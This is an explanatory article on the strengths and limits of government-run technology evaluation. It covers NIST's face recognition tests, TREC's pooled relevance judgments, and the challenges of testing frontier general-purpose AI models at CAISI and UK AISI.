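# Strengths and limits of government-run evaluation of frontier general-purpose AI

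## What a government technology evaluation is

A government technology evaluation is a test in which a public agency sets many organizations' systems the same task, scores them all by one rule and publishes the scores. In the United States the main agency for this work is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national measurement laboratory. According to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, the agency started with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", which a presidential order of September 2026 substituted for "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, as Hendrix explains in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). On paper, the fingerprint matchers of the 1960s are now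 super intelligence.)

NIST's best-known tests evaluate systems that each do one job, such as comparing faces or finding documents that answer a query. Governments now want equally trusted measurements of large language models, which write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject.

### The parts of an evaluation

Software at a passport gate decides whether two photographs show the same person. A test of that software has six parts: a task, test data, a way to run the system on the data, a metric (the rule that turns answers into a number), a referee, and a published result. Any one of these can fail even when the others are sound.

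The task specifies the input and the required output. Here the input is two images and the output is a similarity score. The operator picks a threshold, and the software reports a match for any score above it. The most common problem is that the task differs from the one people care about. For example, police looking for an unknown face among a million mugshots need a search, and a good result on pairs can mislead them. Software that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 will return about ten wrong faces from a gallery of that size. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure.

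Test data are the pairs of photographs, with the right answer for each. If a clerk filed two people under one name, the test will count it as an error when software correctly tells them apart. If the photographs are sharp, front-facing portraits, the score will overstate how well a product works with dim side views. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* points out that the same algorithm can do better or worse depending on image quality. And if the developer trained the software on the photographs in the test, a high score may reflect memory. This is called contamination, and the standard defense is sequestered data, meaning items or answers that the evaluator keeps from everyone whose system is under test.

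Either the evaluator or the developer then has to run the software on the photographs. In NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE, called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023), developers submit compiled libraries, which NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes as "black-box", and NIST runs them on its own machines without inspecting how they work. If an evaluator sent the photographs to the developer instead, the photographs would no longer be secret, and nobody outside the company could be sure that the software had worked unaided. TREC, the series of shared tests of search systems that NIST began in 1992, does let participants run their own software, on documents that everyone receives. An evaluator can also query a system over the network through its application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. NIST (2025) did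 this for a set of applications built on generative AI. The developer keeps the software, but every test item passes through the developer's computers.

The metric looks like the easy part and is not. Suppose a test holds 1,000 pairs, of which 990 show different people. Software that answers "different" every time scores 99 percent and never recognizes anybody. Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who ran the face tests, told the reporter of Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a single percentage cannot express a face algorithm's accuracy. It takes two:

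- The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the software accepts as the same person.
- The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects.

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so a vendor could make either rate look good at the expense of the other. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, NIST's verification tests hold the false match rate to one in 100,000 or one in a million and compare algorithms on how many genuine pairs they miss at that setting. To check a rate of one in a million, a tester needs millions of pairs of different people. This is feasible for faces because photographs of 3,000 people yield about 4.5 million such pairs, though pairs that share a face are not independent evidence.

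The government evaluator chooses the task, data and threshold, and applies the scoring rule. When the task is to identify people in photographs, the right answer is whoever was photographed, so scoring requires little judgment. The earlier choices require more, and a vendor's own staff could, without lying, select the kind of picture their product handles best. NIST describes its face evaluations as "independent, free, open, and public". The word "free" deserves as much attention as "independent", because it means that no vendor pays the evaluator for a score.

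A published result can be inadequate because it omits the conditions under which it was obtained, was published only because someone liked it, or arrives late. NIST's 2019 face recognition report covered prototypes that developers had submitted in November 2018. That lag is tolerable for a product that stays on sale for years.

A benchmark consists of a task, test data and a metric. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as "essentially a standardized test for AI". Anyone can download a public benchmark and run it. But access to the system, the referee and the published result depend on an institution and on what developers will agree to, and much of the trust in the older tests came from these elements.

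### What changes with a general-purpose model

Developers train a general-purpose model on a very large body of text, and often on images and code. The model can then carry out a wide range of tasks that nobody built it for individually, with the user describing each task in a prompt. "Frontier" models are those with the most advanced capabilities at a given time. Evaluators of face software can mostly tell what to test from what the product is for, but evaluators of a general-purpose model have to choose a few tasks from an unlimited number and then argue about what success on them implies for the rest.

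Scoring also gets harder, because two good summaries of a report may share hardly a sentence, whereas an answer of "same person" is either right or wrong. Evaluators can pay people to grade the summaries or have another language model do it, though the grader is then similar to the model being tested. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, accepts model graders if evaluators compare a representative sample of the grades with human judgments. It also warns that automation pulls testers toward whatever a machine can score easily.

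An evaluator's access to a model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behavior. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model. One that NIST has assessed is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The developer of a closed model, such as the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service.

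An open-weight model is therefore closer to the compiled library that a face recognition vendor hands over, although the evaluator must supply the machines and install the model correctly. Mistakes are easy to make and can lower the score without producing an error message, for example if someone stores the weights at lower precision to save memory or formats the prompts slightly differently from the way the model expects. The International Network also cautions that two commercial providers may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities". It advises trying a few items first and checking whether the results roughly agree with published ones.

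Test results also depend on scaffolding, which is the prompts, tools and control software around a model. For example, a model asked to fix a faulty computer program has to guess at a repair if it sees only the program text and gets one reply. If the same model can repeatedly run the program, read the error message and edit the code, it may well repair faults that it missed before, even though its weights haven't changed. Two laboratories can therefore publish different scores for the same model and both be right, because each has measured the model together with its scaffolding.

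Settings have a similar effect. Many models let the user choose how much "reasoning" the model does before answering, and more reasoning generally raises both scores and costs. The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving an item on each try, and the tries are independent. Its expected score is 30 percent if only the first try counts, but about 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵) if the evaluator gives credit when any of five tries succeeds (the "pass@5" rule). A model's answers can also vary between runs even with the deliberate randomness in its output switched off, because the way a provider groups incoming requests can alter them. Evaluators therefore run each item several times.

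A tester of face software gives every algorithm the same images and thinks no more about it. Here that instinct can go wrong. A prompt that suits one model and confuses another reveals little about what the confused one could do with better instructions. The International Network separates grading, which should be identical for every model, from prompts and settings, which may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. Evaluators call the search for those conditions capability elicitation. It brings its own hazard, because someone who keeps adjusting prompts until the score goes up may simply be fitting them to the test. The guide's remedy is to split the items:

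| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 items | Trying things out by hand |
| Tuning | 70–80 percent of items | Adjusting prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30 percent of items | The reported score only |

The percentages are a rule of thumb. The scheme requires evaluators to hide part of the test from themselves, whereas sequestering face images keeps the answers from developers.

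### NIST, CAISI and UK AISI

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it NIST in 1988. Its Information Access Division has done much of its testing of information technology. In 2021 the division had groups for images, retrieval, multimodal information, and visualization and usability, according to the National Academies' *Information Access Division* (2021). The Image Group runs the face tests, and the Retrieval Group runs TREC. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

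The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a separate and much younger body inside NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's list uses the older abbreviation for assessments from earlier in 2026, such as the one of GLM-5.2.

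NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out CAISI's official remit, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The remit also covers comparing the capabilities of American models with those of adversaries' models, whether or not those capabilities are dangerous. CAISI's staff also write guidance on evaluation methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft that they opened for comment in January 2026. The draft recommends automated benchmarks mainly to organizations short of time, expertise or money, and acknowledges that these benchmarks cannot meet every purpose.

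The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It has worked with its American counterpart, first to test a model before release and in 2026 to assess the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### Measuring, testing for dangers, regulating

These bodies test both how well models perform and how dangerous they could be. AITE measures performance, so a high score is good news for the developer. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI, tests for dangers. Its questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer might help someone make a useful substance or a harmful one. FedScoop reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were typically right about half the time,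 and the best were right about two-thirds of the time. Even models that recognized a question as potentially dual-use mostly answered it. DualChem works like any other benchmark, with questions withheld from developers, but its scores have to be read differently because a model that gets more questions right may be more useful to poisoners as well as chemists.

A model may also refuse to answer a question it is able to answer, so testers who want to measure its capabilities have to decide whether to have the developer turn off the safeguards. A low score with safeguards on is evidence of how the product behaves as sold, but only weak evidence of what the model can do.

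Evaluating a technology is different from regulating it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars, publishes the data and then sets mandatory standards for carmakers, a comparison the Associated Press draws in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST stops after publication and, according to IEEE's *NIST*, "does not regulate industries or enforce standards on a mandatory basis". That has probably made it easier for companies to hand over their software, since a poor score brings embarrassment and perhaps lost sales, but no penalty from NIST. It also means that NIST has depended on companies' willingness to take part.

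In a draft on AI measurement, NIST staff wrote that they did not think a single meaningful metric or method could measure "all of AI as we currently know it", and that even with great effort the agency could not deal with every application one at a time. They planned to build evaluations where the need was greatest. For decades that meant choosing a bounded task, such as matching faces, and testing it thoroughly. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, and its developer often will not let it leave the company. This raises the question of which parts of the older evaluations still apply.

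## Face recognition: testing submitted software on images no developer has seen

NIST has more control over its face recognition tests than over any of its other older tests. It holds the photographs, receives the software and owns the machines. The tests began as occasional campaigns. In 2002 the best algorithms failed on 20 percent of comparisons, according to Live Science's *Feds*, and five years later NIST reported a twentyfold improvement. Since February 2017 developers have been able to enter the one-to-one track, which compares two photographs, at almost any time. A one-to-many track, in which the software searches a gallery for a single face, opened a year later. In 2023 NIST renamed the program and split it in two. Recognition stayed in FRTE, and other image analysis, such as judging photo quality, moved to a sister series. The rules for taking part did not change, according to NIST's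 *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page last updated in April 2025.

### From published interface to public report

NIST starts by publishing an interface. In the version set out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) (Ongoing) Still Face 1:1 Verification* (Grother and Ngan, 2017), every developer writes a few C++ functions with the same prescribed names, inputs and outputs. One function turns a photograph into a template, a small block of numbers that represents the face. Another takes two templates and returns a similarity score. NIST's program calls these functions. The agency also lists its processors and offers its operating system for download, so developers can test their software on a similar machine.

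Developers must then sign NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*. They cannot enter anonymously, and NIST publishes all results under the organization's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the software, so it cannot hide a bad score by withdrawing. In return, NIST promises to protect the software as proprietary information, keep it from third parties, and use it only for the test and for reruns that correct errors. Developers may advertise their results if they state that NIST does not endorse them.

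Developers submit an encrypted, compiled library that contains the trained model. The library must run without license keys and stay usable for at least six months.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) lists the five steps that NIST then takes: validation, timing, full evaluation, report generation and publication. Each step has to succeed before the next begins. For validation, the developer runs the software on a few sample images and sends NIST the output. NIST runs the same images and checks that the templates and scores are identical. This catches a faulty installation before it can affect the results, and a similar check could help people who install large open-weight models.

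Time limits exclude software too slow to be practical. The 2017 plan allowed one second on one processor core to make a template from a 640-by-480-pixel image, and five milliseconds to compare two templates. Ninety percent of operations had to meet the limits. If the software is too slow or crashes, NIST sends it back with whatever diagnostic information it has.

During the run, the software may not contact a server or touch any file or device outside the interface. If NIST catches it trying, NIST stops all of the submitting organization's tests, deletes its reports and may make the violation public. The software must also be "stateless", meaning that it gives the same output for the same input whatever it has processed before. Otherwise it could adapt to the test photographs during the run. The 2017 plan still included a training function, with up to 12 hours for 6,000 images. By November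 2019 the rules forbade software to adapt to any data that NIST passed to it. Grother and colleagues explained that customers almost always run face recognition software exactly as shipped, so a test with on-site training would measure performance that few of them get.

A developer who never sees the photographs still sees the scores and can use them to adjust the next version. NIST therefore limits how often each developer may submit. The minimum interval was three months in 2017 and four months by 2019, and it had not changed as of April 2025. NIST says the limit is meant to slow tuning to the test data and save computing time. NIST (2019) also made high accuracy in the one-to-one track a requirement for entering the one-to-many track. The program also depends on one agency's staff and machines. NIST closed it to new algorithms during the pandemic in 2020 and put face and iris tests on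 hold in 2025 for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

NIST uses scripts to regenerate the public report whenever another algorithm finishes testing, so a company's new entry appears next to its rivals' existing ones. Under the 2019 rules, the main pages showed only each developer's two latest algorithms. They could therefore omit an older algorithm that performed better, although NIST kept its report in an archive.

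### How the threshold trades one error for another

In one-to-one tests, a threshold, T, determines the two error rates from the passport gate. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of image pairs showing different people that the software accepts as the same person, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects.

Searches need their own pair of rates, because some of the people searched for are in the gallery and others are not. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, define them as follows:

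- False positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at T or higher ÷ all searches for people not in the gallery
- False negative identification rate (FNIR) = searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person at T or higher and within the top R candidates ÷ all searches for people in the gallery

If the software crashes or cannot find a face in the photograph, NIST counts that as a miss, so a developer cannot improve its score by having the software reject difficult photographs.

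If searching a gallery of N people consists of N independent comparisons, FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ, which is roughly N × FMR when the result is small. Holding FPIR to one in a thousand in a gallery of 12 million people therefore requires a false match rate of about one in 12 billion.

The algorithm Microsoft-4, from the 2018 study, illustrates the trade. NIST loaded photographs of 12 million people and ran 154,549 searches for people who were in the gallery and 331,254 for people who were not. With the threshold at zero, the software always offers a best guess. The published rates translate into these counts:

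| Threshold | Right person missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, counting only the top candidate | about 700 (0.45 percent) | 331,254 (100 percent) |
| High enough for an FPIR of 0.001 | about 24,400 (15.8 percent) | about 330 (0.1 percent) |

The same software produced both rows. In most of the additional misses, it ranked the right person first but with a score too low to pass the threshold.

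The row that matters depends on the job. A detective with one photograph and a few hours to spare can set the threshold at zero and look through 50 candidates. A passport office with 10,000 applications a day can't review that many candidates for each one, so it needs a higher threshold. In an example from Grother and colleagues, such an office has enough reviewers for ten cases an hour and sets the threshold for an FPIR of 0.024. That produces 240 cases a day, which the reviewers can handle only if they work around the clock.

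The choice of threshold also changes which algorithm performs best. Microsoft-4 had the lowest miss rate when only rank mattered, but at the strict threshold SIAT-1's miss rate was 10.7 percent, much lower than Microsoft-4's.

### The 2018 study of searches

The 2018 study tested 127 algorithms. They came from 45 developers according to its summary, but from 39 companies and one university according to the next page. The main collection held 26.6 million portrait photographs, mostly police mugshots, of 12.3 million people. Three smaller collections were harder: 3.2 million webcam pictures, 2.5 million photographs by journalists and amateurs, and 90,000 faces cut from surveillance-style video.

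NIST (2018) reported that searches failed 5 percent of the time in 2010, 4 percent in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. The comparison between the last two figures is unusually clean, because the team rebuilt the earlier gallery of 1.6 million people and repeated the test exactly. The best algorithm of October 2013 failed to put the right person first in 4.1 percent of searches, while the best of June 2018 failed in 0.23 percent. NIST based its headline claim that the software had become 20 times better on this comparison.

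At a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.001, the best miss rate fell from 9.7 to 1.6 percent, a sixfold improvement. That is still remarkable, but an agency that needs few false alarms got a much smaller improvement than the headline figure.

Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to convolutional neural networks, a type of machine-learning model that had replaced older methods across the industry. At least 28 developers submitted algorithms that beat the best one from 2013. Other algorithms still had error rates above 50 percent in some tests, and the researchers say nobody should deploy them.

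A test on this scale could also separate the causes of failure. One of the larger causes was the time between photographs. The team loaded the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with later ones. Microsoft-4's miss rate rose from 0.32 percent after two years to 1.6 percent after 18, while that of a weaker algorithm, RankOne-2, rose from 2.1 to 15.4 percent. Enlarging the gallery from 640,000 people to 12 million raised Microsoft-4's miss rate only from 0.27 to 0.45 percent. All five algorithms that the team tested on identical twins failed to tell them apart.

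### The 2019 study of demographic differences

A low average error rate can hide a high one for a particular group. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) looked for such differences in 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits, and border crossings. Every collection recorded sex and age, but only the mugshots recorded race. For the others, the team used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

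The important design decision was to use one threshold for everybody, as a real border gate does. Most academic studies had instead adjusted the threshold to give every group the same false positive rate and then compared the misses. With a single threshold, false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. If the group with the lowest rate has one false match per 100,000 pairs, a hundredfold difference means one per 1,000 in the group with the highest.

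On the good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China reversed this pattern for East Asian faces. Among the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had higher rates than men, and children and the elderly had higher rates than the middle-aged. Searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots produced more false positives for African American women, though NIST noted that this did not hold for every algorithm and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

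The study measured the differences but did not investigate their causes. Grother suggested that more varied training data might reduce them, and the results for Chinese algorithms fit that idea but do not prove it. The study also clarified that much of the public debate rested on two papers about software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task from recognizing who the person is.

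### Results in 2026

By October 2026, NIST's table of one-to-one verification results covered 451 developers, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*. Neurotechnology, which competes in the test, copied the best and middle results from the table on October 19. Its account is fairly credible because it shows the company behind its best rival in all six comparisons.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
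|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa with border, head turned 45 degrees or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border with unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

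The best developers have almost no room left to improve on mugshots, where their miss rate was 0.21 percent in March 2023 and is 0.20 percent now. Kiosk photographs are still difficult, partly because travelers aren't told to look up. The table is more useful for comparing the best developers with the median one, which misses about 17 times as many genuine pairs as the best on border photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that an entry ranked 112th in that comparison in March 2026 missed 1.08 percent.

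In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in every type of mugshot search, including the search of 12 million people. The announcement gives ranks and a percentage improvement but no error rates. In July 2024 the Japanese company NEC reached a miss rate of 0.15 percent at an FPIR of 0.001, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The best figure at that setting in 2018, for a gallery of 12 million, was 10.7 percent. The galleries may differ, but so large a drop is hard to explain by the choice of photographs alone.

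### Why the method suited faces

The correct answers came from the records of the agencies that supplied the photographs, and those records contain mistakes. In the collection from 2014, a few people seem to have been enrolled under two identities, so the test counted a false positive when software correctly matched them. By 2018 the best algorithms left the right person out of the top 50 about as rarely as clerical errors occurred, so better software would hardly have improved that score.

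The definition of an error also stayed the same. NIST has reported both kinds of search error since 2002, and a miss meant the same thing in 2018 as in 2013. New methods spread through the industry between those years, but the old test could still measure them because it depended only on the software's inputs and outputs.

The submitted software was small enough for NIST to run on its own computers. Templates from Microsoft and its competitors took up between 256 bytes and about four kilobytes each. At one kilobyte each, the templates for a gallery of 12 million photographs need about 12 gigabytes, and the computers in NIST's 2017 plan had 192 gigabytes of memory. Even if each core took a full second per photograph, one of these 28-core machines could process the gallery in about five days. NIST did not need graphics processors to run the software, though developers needed them to train it.

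NIST got the photographs for its 2019 study from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, which had collected them while issuing visas, checking travelers and investigating crimes. A private evaluator would struggle to find millions of people with several dated portraits each. The government already had them on file and had paid for their collection out of other budgets.

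### Missing photographs and missing consent

Because the test photographs were collected for other purposes, they have gaps that nobody planned. The mugshots in the one-to-one test show only adults in the United States. The visa and border photographs cover more than 100 countries, but in proportions that reflect who travels. The March 2023 results still included "wild" photographs, such as news pictures of people who are not posing, but none of the six comparisons in the 2026 table uses them. NIST tests video separately, in a series that includes *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024).

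Seemingly minor decisions about which images to keep can also change the scores. When NIST assembled its 2014 mugshot collection, it discarded pictures in which a face detector found no face, and this probably removed many badly exposed ones. NIST filtered the 2018 collection more leniently, and at most threshold settings the same algorithms missed about twice as many people on it.

The people in these photographs did not volunteer to help test commercial software. Someone under arrest cannot refuse a mugshot, and a visa applicant can refuse a photograph only by giving up the trip. Critics can fairly object that the government took the pictures for one purpose and uses them for another, that companies profit from the results, and that the burden falls largely on people who have been arrested or are foreign. In 2019, the image categories NIST told developers to prepare for included child exploitation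 photographs, whose subjects could not have consented.

NIST can answer some of the concerns about using people's photographs. Its 2019 demographic study used only images from authorized government processes, and none from social media or video surveillance. For its 2018 study, however, NIST downloaded some of the "wild" pictures from websites. In its report on one-to-one tests, NIST (2020) cites the Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects human subjects in research. Sequestering the images also incidentally protects the people in them from further use of their faces by the companies.

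But none of these measures gives the people in the gallery a choice. NIST seeks permission only to publish photographs. The subjects of the aircraft boarding test photographs in the 2018 report had agreed in writing to publication, and NIST masked the faces of bystanders who had not. It did not get written consent from the millions of people whose faces it used to calculate the error rates.

### From tested software to a working system

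NIST tests prototypes and states that it does not test the finished products built around them. A police force may also be running a version several years older than the one in the table. In 2018, when accuracy was changing fast, Grother and colleagues advised buyers to check whether their installed software predated the algorithms in the study.

A study of face recognition at airports also left out cameras, although Grother called them "an influential variable". NIST (2021) therefore outlined further tests that airlines and immigration authorities could run with their own equipment.

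The largest omission is the human reviewer. When detectives set the threshold at zero, every search returns candidates, including searches for people who are not in the gallery. The reviewer then determines whether an innocent person comes under suspicion. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people vary widely in their ability to compare faces and that some are poor at it, but their study did not cover human performance or the interaction between reviewer and software. They advised system owners to measure their own algorithm on their own images, perhaps with the help of a testing laboratory. Such a test would account for the camera and the local population, but an agency that relies on human reviewers would have to test them as well.

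## Text retrieval: shared documents and pooled human judgments

For its face tests, NIST collects the software and keeps the data. In TREC, it does nearly the reverse. NIST gives participants the documents and queries, and they run their own search systems at their own sites and send back ranked lists of documents. Human assessors then decide which of those documents are relevant. Nobody can train a system on the answer key, because it does not exist until participants have submitted their lists. However, NIST does not see how the lists were produced. Participants label each run (one system's complete set of lists) "automatic" or "manual", and NIST has to rely on the label.

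TREC grew out of military research. Around 1990 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, to help build a large test collection. Harman suggested releasing it publicly and holding a workshop to compare systems (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, 2010). The collection for the first TREC held about 750,000 documents, while the largest in wide use at the time held about 12,000. Twenty-five groups and about 100 people attended the first meeting, in November 1992 (Harman, *Overview of TREC-1*). NIST later divided the program into tracks, each with its own task, such as searching legal records or filtering spam.

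### How pooling works

A TREC test collection consists of documents, topics and relevance judgments. A topic describes what someone wants to know, in more detail than a typical query. The design descends from Cyril Cleverdon's experiments at Cranfield in the 1960s, which assumed that every document had a label for every query. With 750,000 documents and 50 topics, that would take 37.5 million decisions. NIST uses a shortcut called pooling, which Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, describes roughly as follows:

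1. Take the top k documents for the topic from each run.
2. Merge them and remove duplicates. The result is the pool.
3. Have the person who wrote the topic read every document in the pool and mark it relevant or not.
4. Treat every document outside the pool as not relevant.
5. Score each run against these judgments.

According to the lecture slides *Test Collections*, participants in TREC's main task submitted their top 1,000 documents for each topic, and NIST pooled the top 100. Ian Soboroff, a NIST computer scientist, says the work for a typical track takes six contractors two to four weeks.

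Suppose three systems search for documents on one topic, and k is 3:

| Rank | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D4 | D9 | D6 |
| 2 | D9 | D1 | D9 |
| 3 | D2 | D4 | D3 |
| 4 | D7 | D2 | D4 |
| 5 | D6 | D8 | D1 |

The top three rows have nine entries but only six different documents: D1, D2, D3, D4, D6 and D9. The assessor reads these and marks D1, D2, D4 and D6 relevant. Nobody reads D7 or D8, so both count as not relevant.

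System A has relevant documents at ranks 1, 3 and 5. Its precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, is 3/5, or 0.6. Precision would be the same if A had put its three relevant documents last. Average precision also rewards good ordering. To compute it, take the precision at each rank where a relevant document appears, add these values, and divide by the number of relevant documents known for the topic:

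AP = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.57

A missed D1 adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor. Averaging over all topics gives the system's mean average precision.

### Unjudged documents and disagreeing assessors

System A gets credit for D6 only because System C ranked it first, which put it in the pool. Had C not taken part, nobody would have judged D6. A's average precision would barely change, from 0.57 to 0.56, but if C's developers later scored their system against those judgments, they would get 0.22 instead of 0.53. Pooling can therefore penalize a system for finding good documents that no other system found. Researchers keep using TREC collections for years, often to test systems that never contributed to the pool.

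Justin Zobel looked for this bias in 1998 by removing the relevant documents that only one TREC run had contributed, then rescoring that run. With many runs feeding each pool, most runs' scores fell only slightly. Soboroff cites this work among the evidence that pooled judgments are sufficient for the systems that fed the pool and also useful for later ones, "as long as certain properties are maintained". The main requirement, as Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues explain in *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections*, is that the pool contains enough of the relevant documents that those outside it can safely be counted as not relevant. That is harder in a big collection. One that TREC used in 2024 held 113.5 million passages, and assessors working without software help had pools of about 332 per topic, or one passage in 340,000.

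People also disagree about which documents are relevant. To find out how much this matters, Ellen Voorhees of NIST obtained three sets of judgments for each of 48 topics. Picking one set for each topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible answer keys, and Voorhees sampled 100,000 of them, according to the seminar notes *26-Sep Voorhees* (2013). Voorhees also tried keys made from the union or the intersection of all three assessors' judgments.

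The usual measure for comparing two rankings is Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and a tau of 0.9 means that 5 percent of pairs are in opposite orders. Voorhees (1998) found "very high correlations" between the rankings despite "substantial differences" in the judgments. A strict assessor tends to lower every system's score, so the scores can change without changing the order. TREC scores are therefore much better for comparing systems than for measuring how good any one system is.

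The test stops working if the judgments are too wrong. Soboroff recalls that this result surprised him and that in 2001 he tried an extreme version, labeling random documents from the pool as relevant. The best systems then looked like the worst. In one year's data, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, but only 3 had retrieved each irrelevant one. Random selection therefore favored systems that retrieved the same documents as many others and penalized those that found good documents the others had missed. Honest disagreement between assessors had not produced that kind of systematic error.

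### What TREC cost and what it returned

In 2008 NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate TREC's economic effect. Rowe and colleagues put the program's cost from 1991 to 2009 at $29.0 million in 2009 dollars. NIST paid $11.2 million, and DARPA and other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the CIA, paid about $16 million. One passage in the report gives the total as $41.7 million, but the itemized costs add up to $29.0 million, and Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) also give about $29 million.

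TREC's data and workshops have no market price, so the team estimated their value through an online survey of researchers. The survey showed each respondent a dollar figure and asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much to their organization's research. It raised the figure after each "yes" and lowered it after each "no" until the answer changed. The opening figure included half the labor cost of the organization's search researchers, multiplied by the number of years it had used TREC. For a company with ten researchers and ten years of use, that came to more than $7 million.

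| | Survey answers only | Extrapolated to other US organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | $105 million | $153 million |
| Benefit after discounting at 7 percent a year | $53 million | $81 million |
| Return per dollar of cost | $3.35 | $5.07 |

These returns are much less precise than they look. Only 93 of the 404 respondents said they worked for American organizations, and 28 of those worked for companies, yet companies accounted for $90 million of the $105 million. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that an opening bid in the millions may bias answers toward it. Just before the bidding, the survey also listed what an organization might have lost without TREC. People who had benefited from TREC were more likely to respond. The calculation assumes that nobody else would have built anything similar in 19 years, and it leaves out participants' working time.

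It also leaves out benefits to people who use search engines. The respondents' guesses implied that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours on web searches between 1999 and 2009, but the team sensibly excluded that number.

TREC probably paid for itself, since its benefits would still have covered its costs even if respondents had overstated its value threefold. The evidence of use is more convincing than the dollar figures. Seventy of the 93 American respondents had published papers using TREC collections. Researchers had also rerun successive versions of search systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving the field but told the RTI team that it had mattered less for web search since the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up in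 size with those search companies used.

### Judging generated answers

In 2024 TREC started a track for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer that cites them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which participants received 105 requests of two or three sentences each and could write up to 400 words in reply. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a separate track, which drew 13 teams and included writing reports in one language from documents in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian.

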